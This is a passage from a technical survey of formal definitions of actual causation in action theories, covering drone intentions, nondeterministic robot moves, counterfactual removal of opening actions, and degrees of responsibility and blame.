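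Each agent has a prioritized list of goals, which may conflict with one another. Because goals concern the future, the logic evaluates them on *paths*, which are infinite sequences of possible actions and the situations they lead to. An agent's *intentions* are the goals it is pursuing. They must be consistent with one another and with what the agent knows, and higher-priority goals are preferred. An agent can therefore drop an intention when it learns that the goal is impossible. A *request* from another agent adds an intention, because the agents are "extremely cooperative" and adopt whatever they are asked to do, even if they have to give up an existing intention.

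We can now use "this agent intends that" in an outcome and look for its causes as before. But finding the causes of an intention doesn't yet explain what the agent did. Rostamigiv and Khan therefore define an *explanation* separately. An action a explains an outcome φ if either of these holds:

- a is a cause of φ.
- Some other action a′ explains φ, an agent performed a′ with a certain intention, and a is a cause of that intention.

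The second clause can apply repeatedly. If a request explains a flight, we can then ask what caused the intention behind the request. A separate program, which the theory treats as a black box, has to identify the intention behind each action.

In the example, a drone can fly from its base to its destination through either X or Y. The controller knows there is a thunderstorm at X, but drone 1 doesn't. A drone can't fly to a place where it knows there is a storm. Drone 1's first priority is to reach the destination, and its second is to visit X on the way. The question is why it visited Y.

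| Time-stamp | Action | Part in explaining the visit to Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | drone 1 takes off | indirect cause |
| 1 | the controller warns drone 1 of the storm at X | none |
| 2 | the controller asks drone 1 to visit Y | cause of the intention |
| 3 | the controller gives drone 2 the same warning | none |
| 4 | the controller sends drone 2 the same request | none |
| 5 | drone 1 flies to Y | primary cause |
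| 6 | drone 1 flies on to the destination | none |

The flight to Y is the primary cause of the visit. The take-off, which Rostamigiv and Khan don't mention here, is an indirect cause because the drone had to be in the air before it could fly to Y. They suppose that the black box identifies the intention behind the flight as "eventually visit Y". They report that the controller's request to drone 1 is the only cause of that intention, so the request also explains the visit.

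(The second warning needs some care. One agent can inform another of a fact only if it doesn't know that the other already knows it. If every agent learned from the first warning, drone 2 would know of the storm, the controller would know that it knew, and the second warning would be impossible. The example therefore needs a rule under which only the addressee learns what the controller said.)

The request explains the visit but is not a cause of it. If we delete the request, drone 1 can still fly to Y, because the precondition for flying doesn't mention intentions. The flight remains in the narrative and the visit still happens, so the request also fails the but-for test. The axioms don't make an agent act on its intentions. Only the black-box program connects the request to the flight, and if it identifies the wrong intention, the explanation will be wrong too.

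### The storm is missing

The explanation of why the drone went by way of Y leaves out the storm, which a person asking the question would expect to hear about. The storm is an initial fact, and initial facts can't be causes. The warning is in the narrative but plays no part in the explanation, because Drone 1 would have adopted the controller's request without any warning.

The request is probably not the only cause of the intention, though. Rostamigiv and Khan represent an agent's intentions by the set of paths on which its chosen goals come true. If the agent intends whatever happens on all of those paths, drone 1 intends to visit Y as soon as it hears the warning, because it can no longer fly to X and the only other way to its destination is through Y. The warning would then be the primary cause of the intention, and the later request would change nothing. The request is the cause only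 if we limit intentions to goals that the agent has explicitly adopted.

Even under the narrower reading, the warning is a cause if we ask why drone 1 no longer intended to visit X. The drone at first intended to visit X before the destination. The warning made that impossible, so it is the primary cause of the change in intention. Explaining why the drone went to Y *rather than* X requires both this answer and the first one, but the definition of an explanation doesn't combine them.

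The definition also leaves out any goal that an agent had from the start. Drone 1 flew on to its destination because getting there was its first priority, and no action in the narrative caused that intention. The explanation of its arrival includes its take-off and two flights, which caused the arrival, and the controller's request, which caused the intention behind the flight to Y. The goal, which most people would give as the reason, can't be part of the explanation because it is not an action. Rostamigiv and Khan describe an alternative by Shvo and colleagues in which explanations are statements instead of actions. One statement explains another if accepting the first would lead an agent to believe the second without contradiction. Such an explanation could mention the storm or the goal.

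Rostamigiv and Khan acknowledge other limits. They consider only achievement causes, and they suggest that maintenance causes would give finer explanations, such as why an agent kept an intention that a later event might have removed. Their cooperative agents also never refuse a request, so the account cannot explain why an agent ignored one.

They argue that such explanations may be easier to understand than those of systems based purely on machine learning, but they illustrate the claim with the drones and don't test it on users. A survey of explanations from agents programmed with beliefs, desires and intentions, reported in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023), gives some reason for caution. Participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included "valuings", roughly what the agent cares about, and there was evidence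 that explanations citing a single factor were too short. "The controller asked it to" cites a single factor and doesn't tell the listener what either the controller or the drone was trying to achieve.

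## Actions with uncertain results, 2024 to 2025

Real actions often have several possible results in a given situation. Each action of the drones, the thief and the robot with two blocks has only one, even though these agents may not know all the facts. A robot that tries to lift a block off a stack may succeed, drop it on the table or leave it where it was. If the record lists only what the robot tried to do, several courses of events fit it, and an action may be a cause in some of them but not in others. *A Logic of Actual Cause for Nondeterministic Domains* (Rostamigiv, Khan and colleagues, 2024) proposes two definitions for such records, one for when an action *possibly causes* an outcome and one for when it *certainly causes* the outcome.

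### The agent acts and the environment reacts

The definitions build on *The Nondeterministic Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2021), which extends the calculus to actions with uncertain results. The agent chooses an action but not the environment's reaction, and the two together determine the result. When an agent flips a coin, flip is the *agent action*, heads or tails is the reaction, and flip(heads) or flip(tails) is the complete *system action*.

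Each system action has a single result in a given situation, so the successor-state axioms keep their usual form and regression still works. The preconditions need more care. PossAg(A, s) means that the agent is able to do A in s, and Poss(A(e), s) means that A can occur there with reaction e. Every theory must satisfy two requirements:

- Poss(A(e), s) → PossAg(A, s). If A can occur with some reaction, the agent is able to do A.
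- PossAg(A, s) → ∃e Poss(A(e), s). If the agent is able to do A, at least one reaction is possible.

Because of the second requirement, the environment cannot block an action that the agent is able to do. It can make the action go badly or make later actions impossible. In one of De Giacomo and Lespérance's examples, an agent starts at position 0 on a track. Going forward takes it one or two positions, and going back takes it exactly one, but it can't go back from 0. If it tries to go forward once and then back twice, and the first action takes it only one position, it returns to 0 after the second action and can't do the third.

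An *execution* of a list of agent actions is a history in which every action on the list occurs with some possible reaction. The list "forward, back, back" has only one execution, in which the agent went forward two positions. So one can learn something about the reactions from a record that lists only the agent's actions.

### A robot on risky ground

Rostamigiv and colleagues' example has four locations in a row, I0 to I3, of which I1 and I2 are risky. A robot that moves to a risky location may become vulnerable to interference. We can call the two reactions *harm* and *safe*. Moving to a risky location can have either reaction, while moving to any other location is always safe. Once the robot is vulnerable, it remains so:

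- Poss(move(i, j, e), s) ↔ At(i, s) ∧ Connected(i, j) ∧ (e = safe ∨ (e = harm ∧ Risky(j, s)))
- Vulnerable(do(a, s)) ↔ ∃i, j (a = move(i, j, harm)) ∨ Vulnerable(s)

The robot starts at I0 and is not vulnerable. It sends a message from there (time-stamp 0), then moves to I1 (1), I2 (2) and I3 (3). The outcome is that it is vulnerable. Only the moves to I1 and I2 have uncertain results, so there are four executions. In each of them we know all the reactions and can apply the 2021 definition of causes unchanged:

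| Reaction at I1 | Reaction at I2 | Vulnerable at the end? | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| harm | harm | yes | move to I1 |
| harm | safe | yes | move to I1 |
| safe | harm | yes | move to I2 (primary), move to I1 (indirect) |
| safe | safe | no | none |

In the third row, the robot became vulnerable when it moved to I2. It could move there only from I1, so the move to I1 is an indirect cause. In the first row, the harm at I2 changed nothing, because the robot was already vulnerable.

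The two definitions combine these verdicts. Let α be the list of agent actions, β an action in that list, t the time-stamp of β, and φ the outcome. Do(α, S₀, s) means that s is an execution of α from the initial situation S₀.

- PossiblyCauses(β, t, φ, α) ↔ ∃s (Do(α, S₀, s) ∧ φ[s] ∧ ∃e Causes(β(e), t, φ, s))
- CertainlyCauses(β, t, φ, α) ↔ ∀s (Do(α, S₀, s) ∧ φ[s] → ∃e Causes(β(e), t, φ, s))

An action is possibly a cause if it is a cause in *some* execution where the outcome holds, and certainly a cause if it is one in *every* such execution. The move to I1 is certainly a cause of the robot's vulnerability, because it is a cause in all three rows where the robot ends up vulnerable. The move to I2 is only possibly a cause. Sending the message and moving to I3 are not possible causes.

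### What "certainly" means

The fourth row doesn't count against the move to I1, although the robot crossed both risky locations unharmed there. Rostamigiv and colleagues reason that someone looking for the cause has already observed the outcome, so any execution without the outcome can't be what happened. (They also require the outcome to hold in at least one execution. Otherwise every action on the list would trivially be a certain cause.)

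An action can therefore "certainly cause" an outcome without being certain to cause it. If risky ground harmed the robot only once in a million crossings, the move to I1 would still certainly be a cause of its vulnerability. This makes sense for an investigator, but it would mislead a robot deciding whether to move. For planning, De Giacomo and Lespérance have a separate relation, which requires that the robot can complete the list of actions whatever the reactions, and the outcome then always holds. Moving to I1 and I2 doesn't meet this condition.

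The move to I1 is a certain cause only because the robot had to pass through I1 to reach I2. When the attempts are independent, there may be no certain cause. Suppose someone flips a coin twice, and the outcome is that heads has come up at least once. The first flip is the cause if it came up heads, and otherwise the second flip is. Each flip is therefore a possible cause but not a certain one, even though one of them must have caused the outcome.

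"Possibly" can mean anything from a remote chance to near certainty. Suppose each risky move harms the robot with probability p, independently of the other. Given that the robot ended up vulnerable, the probability that the move to I2 was a cause is (1 − p)/(2 − p), which is about 50% if p is 0.01 and 9% if p is 0.9. An investigator would want to distinguish these cases, but the definitions contain no probabilities. Probabilities could be added, since De Giacomo and Lespérance describe earlier versions of the calculus, by Reiter and by Bacchus and colleagues, that attach them to results.

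### Going back for a second try

In the robot's journey, the but-for test gives the same result as the achievement definition. Without the move to I1, the later moves are impossible and the robot stays at I0, where nothing can harm it. Without the move to I2, the robot stays at I1, so it avoids becoming vulnerable only if the reaction at I1 was safe.

The agreement ends if the robot goes to I1, returns to I0 and goes to I1 again. These three moves have time-stamps 0 to 2, and only the visits to I1 are risky. To apply the but-for test to the first move, we delete it, skip the return (which has become impossible) and keep the recorded reaction to the last move:

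| Reaction on first visit | Reaction on second visit | Achievement causes | Does the outcome depend on the first move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| harm | harm | move at 0 | no |
| harm | safe | move at 0 | yes |
| safe | harm | moves at 0, 1 and 2 | no |

The achievement definition counts the first move as a cause in every row, so the move is certainly a cause, yet it passes the but-for test in only one row. The first row is an ordinary case of preemption. The last row resembles the cooling system that failed, was repaired and failed again. The robot had to leave I0 before it could set out a second time, but without the harmless first trip it would have been at I0 anyway. "Certainly" here means only that the definition gives the same verdict in every execution, which doesn't make the verdict more convincing.

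The test also assumes that the environment would have reacted to the last move as recorded even if the robot had not made the first trip. Nothing in the theory implies this. If we leave the reaction open, the robot *might* have escaped in all three rows. Beckers uses this weaker "might" in nondeterministic structural models, and by that standard the first move passes the test in all three. A but-for definition for uncertain actions would have to specify which of these two readings it uses.

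### Is the environment a cause?

The robot cannot become vulnerable without at least one harmful reaction. In the execution where it was safe at I1 and harmed at I2, a safe reaction at I2 would have prevented the outcome even if the robot had made the same moves. The harmful reaction therefore passes the but-for test, but under the new definitions only an agent action can be a possible or certain cause.

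Rostamigiv and colleagues considered treating the environment's choices as causes, for instance when only certain reactions can bring about an outcome. They decided against it because the consequences were unclear, and asked whether it is reasonable "to assign responsibility/blame to nature". Khan and colleagues kept this position in 2025.

The reason isn't very strong, because something can be a cause without being to blame. Lightning can cause a forest fire, and the 2018 definition already allowed natural events in the narrative. The decision also makes the verdict depend on how we write the theory. De Giacomo and Lespérance mention another way to model a coin flip, which they find cumbersome. The agent's flip only makes two natural events possible, "heads" and "tails", and one of them follows. If we wrote the robot's theory that way and recorded the events, the achievement condition would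 make the harmful event the primary cause and the robot's move an indirect one.

Leaving out the environment suits someone who wants to know which of the agent's choices mattered. When the environment's reactions are known, the answer still includes them, because the causes are then system actions such as move(I1, I2, harm).

### Removing one action at a time

A program could find the possible and certain causes by checking every execution, but the number of executions grows exponentially with the number of moves. Twenty moves with two possible reactions each have over a million executions. The 2024 paper proves that questions about both kinds of cause can be translated into formulas that regression can handle. However, the translation still covers every execution, and Rostamigiv and colleagues acknowledge that it produces large formulas.

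Khan and colleagues therefore extended regression itself in 2025. Their main tool is a rule that reduces a question about causes after an action a to a question about causes before it. If the outcome φ is false after a, it has no causes. If φ is true after a, then an action b is a cause in exactly three cases:

- **The last action is the cause.** φ was false before a, and b is a itself.
- **The last action changed nothing.** φ was already true before a, and b was a cause of φ in the narrative without a.
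- **The last action was the primary cause and b prepared the way.** φ was false before a, and b was a cause of "a is possible, and φ would hold after it" in the narrative without a.

(The printed rule doesn't require a to be possible, but the definitions of possible and certain causes supply that condition.)

We can test whether the move to I1 was a cause of the robot's being vulnerable in the case where it was safe at I1 and harmed at I2. The robot was already vulnerable before it moved to I3, so we can drop that last move without changing the question. The move to I2 made the robot vulnerable, so we drop it too and ask what made it possible for the robot to move there and be harmed. The robot had to be at I1, and the move to I1 put it there, so that move was a cause.

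To handle unknown reactions, Khan and colleagues rewrite "β certainly causes φ" as the condition that, after every execution, either φ is false or β is a cause of it. They then remove the last agent action and put "for every possible reaction" in front of what remains, repeating this until they reach S₀. For a possible cause, the condition is that, after some execution, φ is true and β is a cause of it, and the phrase they add is "for some possible reaction".

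They carry out the full derivation for a shorter narrative that contains only the moves to I1 and I2. If e₁ and e₂ are the reactions to those moves, the question whether the move to I1 is certainly a cause comes down to whether this formula is true for every combination of reactions:

(e₁ = safe ∧ e₂ = safe) ∨ e₁ = harm ∨ (e₁ = safe ∧ e₂ = harm)

The robot escapes under the first alternative. The move to I1 is the primary cause under the second and an indirect cause under the third. The alternatives cover all four combinations, so the answer is yes.

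Khan and colleagues prove this method correct. As with ordinary regression, the initial facts and the axioms about names are enough to check a regressed statement about possible or certain causes.

The paper doesn't prove that the method is fast. It describes the formulas as "more compact" than those of 2024, but gives no bound on their size, no program and no timings. The rule can make the formulas grow rapidly. When we don't know the last reaction, we may not know whether the last action changed anything, so we have to keep two questions about earlier causes, each with a different outcome. In the derivation for two moves, the formula contains two such questions after one step and four after the next. Simplifying along the way can remove many of them, but the paper doesn't show how many.

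Some difficult cases are probably unavoidable. Suppose each of n actions leaves a different switch on or off, depending on the reaction, and the agent then presses a button. The outcome holds if the button has been pressed or the switches satisfy a complicated formula F, which is false at the start. Pressing the button is certainly a cause if and only if no combination of switch settings satisfies F, since otherwise the outcome might already have been true before the press. Checking this is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, a standard problem for which no known method is always fast.

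### What the robot can find out

An observer who knows the initial facts and sees the actions but not the reactions can't tell which execution took place. If the observer then learns that the outcome holds, the actions they know to be causes are exactly the certain causes. *Reasoning About Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) covers a more general case, where the agent may also be unsure of the initial facts and of whether the outcome holds.

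The new axiom for knowledge covers every reaction the environment could have. After moving to I1, the robot considers both the situations in which it was harmed and those in which it was not. An agent can therefore lose knowledge by acting. The robot knows at first that it isn't vulnerable, but no longer knows this after moving to ground that may be risky. In the deterministic version, an agent keeps its knowledge of a fact unless an action makes the fact false, but here it is sure to keep that knowledge only if the action leaves the fact unchanged under every possible reaction. The robot still knows that it is at I1, because it gets there whatever the reaction.

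In the paper's version of the example, only I2 is risky. The robot knows that exactly one of I1 and I2 is risky, but not which. It performs the same four actions as before and is in fact harmed at I2. It then uses two sensors:

| Stage | Does it know that it is vulnerable? | What it knows about the move to I1 | What it knows about the move to I2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| after the four actions | no | a cause if it is vulnerable | not whether it is a cause |
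| after sensing its vulnerability | yes | a cause | not whether it is a cause |
| after sensing that I2 is risky | yes | a cause | a cause |

When the agent senses that it is vulnerable, it can rule out the histories in which it was lucky, but the harm could still have occurred at either location. Once it senses that I2 is risky, it can infer that I1 is not, so the harm must have occurred at I2, and the agent then knows the reactions as well as the causes.

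A favorable sensor reading can be less informative than an unfavorable one. If the robot checks itself at I1 and finds that it is vulnerable, it learns that I1 is the risky location. If it finds that it isn't vulnerable, it still doesn't know which location is risky, because it may have been lucky at I1.

Sensing can also be a cause here, as in the example of the thief who peeked at the PIN. If the outcome is that the robot *knows* it is vulnerable, sensing its vulnerability is the primary cause, and the moves to I2 and I1 are indirect causes.

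The paper also extends regression to questions about what an agent knows about causes, and again states a correctness theorem but no running times. (The printed rule for sensing mistakenly requires the sensed condition to be both true and false. The proposition behind it correctly has one "if" clause for each case.) The agent still always knows which actions occurred, so the new axiom covers a robot that can't tell how its move turned out, but not one that returns to a room and finds a block broken.

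## A definition by removing the opening actions, 2025

The 2018 definition and its extensions to ignorance and uncertain results identify causes by when an outcome became true. In *What Is a Counterfactual Cause in Action Theories?* (2025), Daxin Liu and Vaishak Belle start instead from the but-for test and look for a simple definition that "almost completely lifts" the test into a language of actions. They remove the narrative's opening actions, up to some point, and check whether the remaining actions still produce the outcome.

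That paper is a short conference abstract with only two examples. Its domain is simpler than the robot's room because every dropped object breaks. The longer version, *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, keeps the definition and adds fragility and quenching, harder examples, a comparison with the 2018 causal chain and a search procedure. The *Conference Program* of a logic programming meeting lists a talk on it for 23 July 2026.

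### Removing and filtering

Let the narrative be α₁, …, αₙ, and let φ be an outcome that is false in S₀ and true at the end. To remove the first k actions, we start again from S₀ and go through αₖ₊₁, …, αₙ in order. As in Hopkins and Pearl's potential situations, we skip any action that is impossible when its turn comes. Liu and Belle call this step *Filter*. The first k actions are the cause of φ if:

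1. φ is true after the first k actions and at every later stage of the narrative.
2. φ is false if we remove the first k actions and filter the rest.
3. No smaller k satisfies conditions 1 and 2.

The whole narrative always satisfies the first two conditions, since removing all its actions leaves S₀, where φ is false. Every outcome the 2025 definition covers therefore has exactly one cause, which the 2018 definition does not guarantee. But the 2025 definition doesn't cover outcomes that were true in S₀, even if they became false and then true again. Those outcomes can have a cause under the 2018 definition.

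This definition builds on a simpler one that needs no narrative. A *minimal cause* of φ is a smallest sequence of actions that makes φ true, starting from a situation where it is false. If we measure size by the number of actions, this is a shortest plan for φ. It shows how someone could bring φ about, but not what actually did. The abstract also omits the requirement that the sequence be executable. Without it, drop(C) alone would be the minimal cause of C's breaking, because the axioms give results even for impossible actions.

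### Three outcomes in the robot's room

In the first example, the robot picks up C, drops it and picks up D. The outcome is that C is broken. Condition 1 requires the stretch to include the drop. If we remove pickup(C) and drop(C), only pickup(D) remains and C stays whole, so the first two actions are the cause. The definition correctly leaves out pickup(D).

In the second example, the robot picks up C and then D, and the outcome is that it holds at least one of them. The outcome is true from pickup(C) onwards, so a stretch of one action meets condition 1. But without pickup(C) the robot still picks up D, so condition 2 fails. Only removing both pickups leaves the robot with nothing, so both together are the cause. In the abstract, Liu and Belle describe pickup(C) as "part of" a cause, while in the longer version they write that it is not a cause.

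The third narrative is pickup(C), drop(C), pickup(D), quench(D), drop(D), and the outcome is that C or D is broken. C breaks at the second action, so condition 1 rules out a stretch of one. The longer stretches give these results:

| Actions removed | What remains after filtering | Is C or D broken? |
|---|---|---|
| pickup(C), drop(C) | pickup(D), quench(D), drop(D) | yes, D |
| pickup(C), drop(C), pickup(D) | nothing | no |

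In the second row, the robot isn't holding D, so it can't quench or drop it. The cause is therefore pickup(C), drop(C) and pickup(D).

Liu and Belle acknowledge that it seems counterintuitive to count pickup(D) among the reasons why C or D is broken when C was already broken. They argue that the action has a role in the counterfactual analysis, because the rival sequence would have broken D, and removing pickup(D) disables that sequence. But removing quench(D) or drop(D) would also have disabled it, and the definition picks out pickup(D) only because it comes first. More generally, they say, if several sequences of actions compete to bring about an outcome, the cause includes all of them except the last, plus part of the last.

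### The authors' defence

Liu and Belle concede that a counterfactual definition "suffers in handling preemption". They point out that the modified Halpern-Pearl definition gives the same verdict in the case of the two pickups. They also see a similarity in method, since both definitions remove the supposed cause and leave the rest of the story unchanged.

The agreement does not extend to the third example. Suppose we write its five actions as variables, with C broken if the robot picked it up and dropped it, and D broken if the robot picked it up, quenched it and dropped it. To save both objects, we have to change one action from each sequence, and any such pair is enough. So under the modified definition, all five actions are parts of causes, including the quenching and the second drop.

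Extra variables can make pickup(C) the sole cause in a structural model, but Liu and Belle consider this close to cheating because the variables already encode the answer. They also ask how many variables the model would need if each competing event consisted of several actions interleaved with those of the others. Their further objection is that an equation expresses causation as well as dependence, whereas dropping C depends on having picked it up but is not caused by it.

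These are reasonable complaints about structural equations. But a narrative already gives the order of the pickups, and the definition makes little use of it. The result is the same whichever object the robot picks up first. Liu and Belle name interleaved events as a weakness of their definition, and they admit that it handles an unfaithful model no better than Halpern and Pearl's does. The advantages they claim are a uniform way of modelling, outcomes with quantifiers, and a language that people already use to program robots. They don't present their examples as proof that one formalism is better than another.

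### The 2018 chain lies inside the cause

Liu and Belle prove that the cause they define always contains the whole achievement causal chain of Batusov and Soutchanski. The outcome was false just before the primary cause, so a stretch that ended any earlier would violate condition 1. The indirect causes all come before the primary cause, so they are in the stretch too.

The cause can include actions outside the chain. Suppose the robot picks up C, drops it and picks up D, and the outcome is that C is broken or the robot holds D. The chain consists of pickup(C) and drop(C). Without these two actions, the robot would still have picked up D and the outcome would still hold, so the cause under Liu and Belle's definition consists of all three actions.

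We learn little about the but-for test from the theorem, because its proof uses only condition 1. Any definition that selects an opening stretch of actions and includes that condition would also contain the chain. The proof does show how to apply the definition. We include every action up to the primary cause, then extend the stretch until removing it prevents the outcome.

Removing a whole stretch of actions has one advantage over removing a single action, because it can also remove something a rival cause depends on. Take the narrative pickup(D), quench(D), drop(D), pickup(D), drop(D), where neither drop passes the but-for test by itself. If we remove the first three actions, we also remove the quenching, so D stays sturdy and the remaining drop doesn't break it. The cause is therefore the first pickup, the quenching and the first drop, the same actions as in the 2018 chain.

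This works only if the shared condition became true during the narrative. C was fragile from the start, so if the robot picks up and drops C twice, removing the first pickup and drop leaves a second pair that would break it. The stretch must then extend to the second pickup, which did not contribute to the breakage.

### Irrelevant actions at the start

The cause must be an opening stretch of the narrative, so it includes every action before the primary cause, relevant or not. When the robot picks up C, picks up D, quenches D and drops it, D breaks only at the last action, so the cause is the entire narrative, including picking up C. The definition would leave out picking up C only if the robot did it after dropping D.

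Liu and Belle attribute the odd results in their examples to outcomes stated with "or". That explanation doesn't cover this case, because the outcome "D is broken" contains no "or".

The definition gives an equally awkward result for the two stones. In Khan and Soutchanski's narrative, Suzy throws, Billy throws, Suzy's stone hits, and then Billy's hits. The bottle breaks when Suzy's stone hits, so condition 1 requires the first three actions. Without them, Billy hasn't thrown and his stone can't hit, so condition 2 also holds. The cause therefore includes Billy's throw, which the 2018 chain and the modified Halpern-Pearl definition both exclude.

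The definition also doesn't include every action that passes the ordinary but-for test. In the example of the lamp with the locked switch, removing only the first action leaves the lamp dark, so the cause is switching the lamp on and does not include locking the switch. An action that protects an outcome is part of the cause only if the stretch of removed actions reaches it. If the robot picks up C, picks up D and drops C, the cause of its holding at least one object consists of both pickups, including pickup(D), which the 2018 chain leaves out.

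An obvious repair is to allow any selection of actions to be removed, not just an opening stretch, and look for the smallest selections whose removal makes the outcome fail. In the story of the broken D, these would be picking up D, quenching it and dropping it, each by itself, and picking up C would no longer count as a cause. But a narrative of n actions has 2ⁿ selections to check, compared with only n non-empty opening stretches.

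### Why bisection can miss the cause

Liu and Belle propose finding the cause by bisection. We test a stretch of about half the narrative. If it satisfies the conditions, we look for a shorter one; otherwise, we look for a longer one. A narrative of a thousand actions would need about ten tests.

Bisection is reliable only if every stretch longer than a successful one is also successful. Condition 1 behaves in this way, because it requires the outcome to remain true to the end. Condition 2 need not. Suppose someone presses an alarm button, jams the smoke detector and lights a match under it. All three actions are always possible, and the outcome is that the alarm has sounded:

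- Sounded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = press ∨ (a = match ∧ ¬Jammed(s)) ∨ Sounded(s)
- Jammed(do(a, s)) ↔ a = jam ∨ Jammed(s)

At first the alarm has not sounded and the detector works. Condition 1 holds for every stretch, since the alarm sounds at the first action. The results for condition 2 are:

| Actions removed | What remains | Has the alarm sounded? | Condition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| press | jam, match | no | holds |
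| press, jam | match | yes | fails |
| press, jam, match | nothing | no | holds |

Pressing the button caused the alarm. Bisection starts with the stretch of two actions, which fails, so it tests only longer stretches and returns all three actions. This result wrongly includes the jamming and the match in the cause, even though the alarm had already sounded.

The error arises because removing the jamming restores a rival that the jamming had blocked. This can't happen in a theory where actions only make facts true and nothing depends on a fact being false, such as the theory of the two stones. In other theories, we can still find the primary cause by bisection, because only condition 1 matters for that. We then have to lengthen the stretch one action at a time and check condition 2 at each step, which takes at most n checks.

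### Carrying the Halpern-Pearl definition elsewhere

Liu and Belle borrow the spirit of the modified Halpern-Pearl definition but leave out its central device, holding other facts fixed. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, keep that device and remove the structural equations. Their definition applies in any framework that specifies what would be true if something else were. A statement A is a cause of φ if:

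- AC1′: A and φ are both true.
- AC2′: there is a true statement τ, from a set of allowed statements, such that φ would be false if A were false and τ were still true.
- AC3′: no weaker statement in the allowed set satisfies AC2′ in place of A. (A weaker statement is one that follows from A but does not imply it.)

In the story of the two stones, A is "Suzy throws" and τ is "Billy's stone does not hit the intact bottle". With τ held fixed, Suzy's throw passes the but-for test for the shattering. The statements no longer have to be lists of variables and values. A cause can be a disjunction ("one of the two threw"), a belief or another counterfactual, if the framework can express it.

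What counts as a cause depends heavily on which statements we allow as τ. Halpern and Pass show that if an allowed statement may contain "or φ is false", everything true becomes a cause of φ. In the robot's room, for example, τ could be "the robot picked up C, or D is not broken". This is true because the robot did pick up C. If it hadn't, and τ were still true, D would not be broken, so picking up C would pass AC2′ as a cause of D's breaking.

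If τ may only list actual values of variables, the new definition agrees with the modified one in structural models. For them to agree in Lewis's possible worlds, τ must also be allowed to include statements of the form "X has its actual value or this particular other value". Lewis considers only the closest worlds where X is different, so without these statements we couldn't choose any other value for X, as the modified definition allows.

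Suppose Bob can stop a bomb by entering a secret 100-digit number, but he runs away and it explodes. The modified definition counts running away as a cause, because entering the right number would have prevented the explosion. Without the extra statement, the verdict depends on what Bob would have entered, so running away is a cause if he knew the number but not if he would have guessed wrong. Halpern and Pass think this is arguably more reasonable. For a one-digit number, they prefer the modified definition's verdict, since Bob could have tried every digit. They are still studying which statements to allow.

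Possible worlds also permit *backtracking*, where supposing that an event didn't happen may change what came before it. If neither child throws in the closest world where Billy doesn't throw, the bottle survives there, and Billy's throw counts as a cause. We can prevent this by including the actual outside setting in τ. Filtering never backtracks this way, because it keeps the initial facts and every later action that is still possible.

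Halpern and Pass extend the approach to explanations, which depend on what an agent knows. An explanation must be enough for the outcome in every case the agent considers possible. In each case where the explanation and the outcome are both true, at least part of the explanation must also be part of a cause. If an agent knows that Suzy threw, but not whether Billy did or whose stone would have arrived first, the explanation of the shattering is that both threw, even though only one of the throws caused it.

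The definition is worked out for structural models and possible worlds, not for action theories. The situation calculus could supply the histories the definition needs, but it has no rule for choosing among them. Filtering provides such a rule when we suppose that certain actions did not occur, but not when we also hold another fact fixed. If we take the story of the stones up to the moment when Suzy's stone breaks the bottle, remove her throw, and require that Billy's stone has not hit, the natural choice is the history in which Billy has thrown and nothing has happened since. The axioms allow this history because a throw makes a hit possible without making it occur. Holding the missing hit fixed would then break no law, whereas Khan and Soutchanski complained that the same step in structural models does. If the theory instead treated a hit as a natural action that must occur as soon as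 it can, the history would be impossible and their complaint would apply here too.

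## Several agents at once and who is responsible, 2004 to 2025

Under all the definitions so far, an action either is a cause of the outcome or it isn't. People also want to know how much each person contributed and whether they should have known better. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, used the Halpern-Pearl definition to define numerical measures that address both questions.

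### Degrees of responsibility

Suppose a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote passes the but-for test. But if five of the winner's voters had voted the other way, the result would have been 6 to 5, and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. The *degree of responsibility* of an event for an outcome is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values we must change before the outcome depends on the event. An event that is not a cause has degree 0. In the 11–0 vote k is 5, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote k is 0, and each of the six winning voters has degree 1. In a 1001–0 vote it falls to 1/501.

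The degrees of responsibility measure how close an event came to being decisive, so to some extent they also measure redundancy. A component whose failure alone would stop a machine has degree 1 for the machine's working. The degrees are not shares of a fixed total, and in the 6–5 vote they add up to 6.

Holding a variable at its actual value does not add to k, because k counts only changes. Suzy's throw therefore has degree 1 in the story of the two stones, since the shattering depends on it once we hold "Billy's stone hits" at 0. If the model leaves out the hits, we have to suppose that Billy did not throw, which is one change, so her degree is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern also consider excluding the combination in which Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and misses. Suzy's degree is then 1/2 in the fuller model too. So the modeller's choices determine whether Billy's throw reduces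 Suzy's responsibility.

These numbers rely on the 2001 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which lets us set the other variables to any values. The modified version lets us hold them only at their actual values, so k would always be 0. To keep degrees of responsibility, we can divide 1 by the size of the smallest cause that includes the event. In the 11–0 vote, any six votes form a cause, so each voter's degree is again 1/6.

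The two methods differ when the versions disagree about what is a cause. In the election that A wins by 17 votes to 2, with a third candidate who gets no votes, the 2001 version gives each of A's voters degree 1/8 and each of the two people who voted against A degree 1/9. The modified version with the new count still gives A's voters 1/8 but gives the other two 0, which is more sensible.

### Blame

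Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility, which depends on the facts, from *blame*, which depends on what the agent believed before acting. They define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, which is the average over the cases the agent thought possible, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose Suzy considers four cases equally likely when she throws. If Billy has already broken the bottle, her degree of responsibility is 0. If both stones will hit at the same moment, it is 1/2. If hers will hit first, or if Billy isn't throwing, it is 1. Her degree of blame is (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4, or 5/8.

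An agent's degree of blame can differ greatly from its degree of responsibility. Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, yet all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

An agent's degree of blame depends on whether we use the beliefs the agent had or the beliefs the agent should have had. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. If the doctor had no idea of the danger, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer may reply that the medical literature describes the danger, so the doctor should have known of it and checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high relative to the beliefs the doctor should have had. Chockler and Halpern leave the choice of beliefs to the court.

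### Two moves at the same moment

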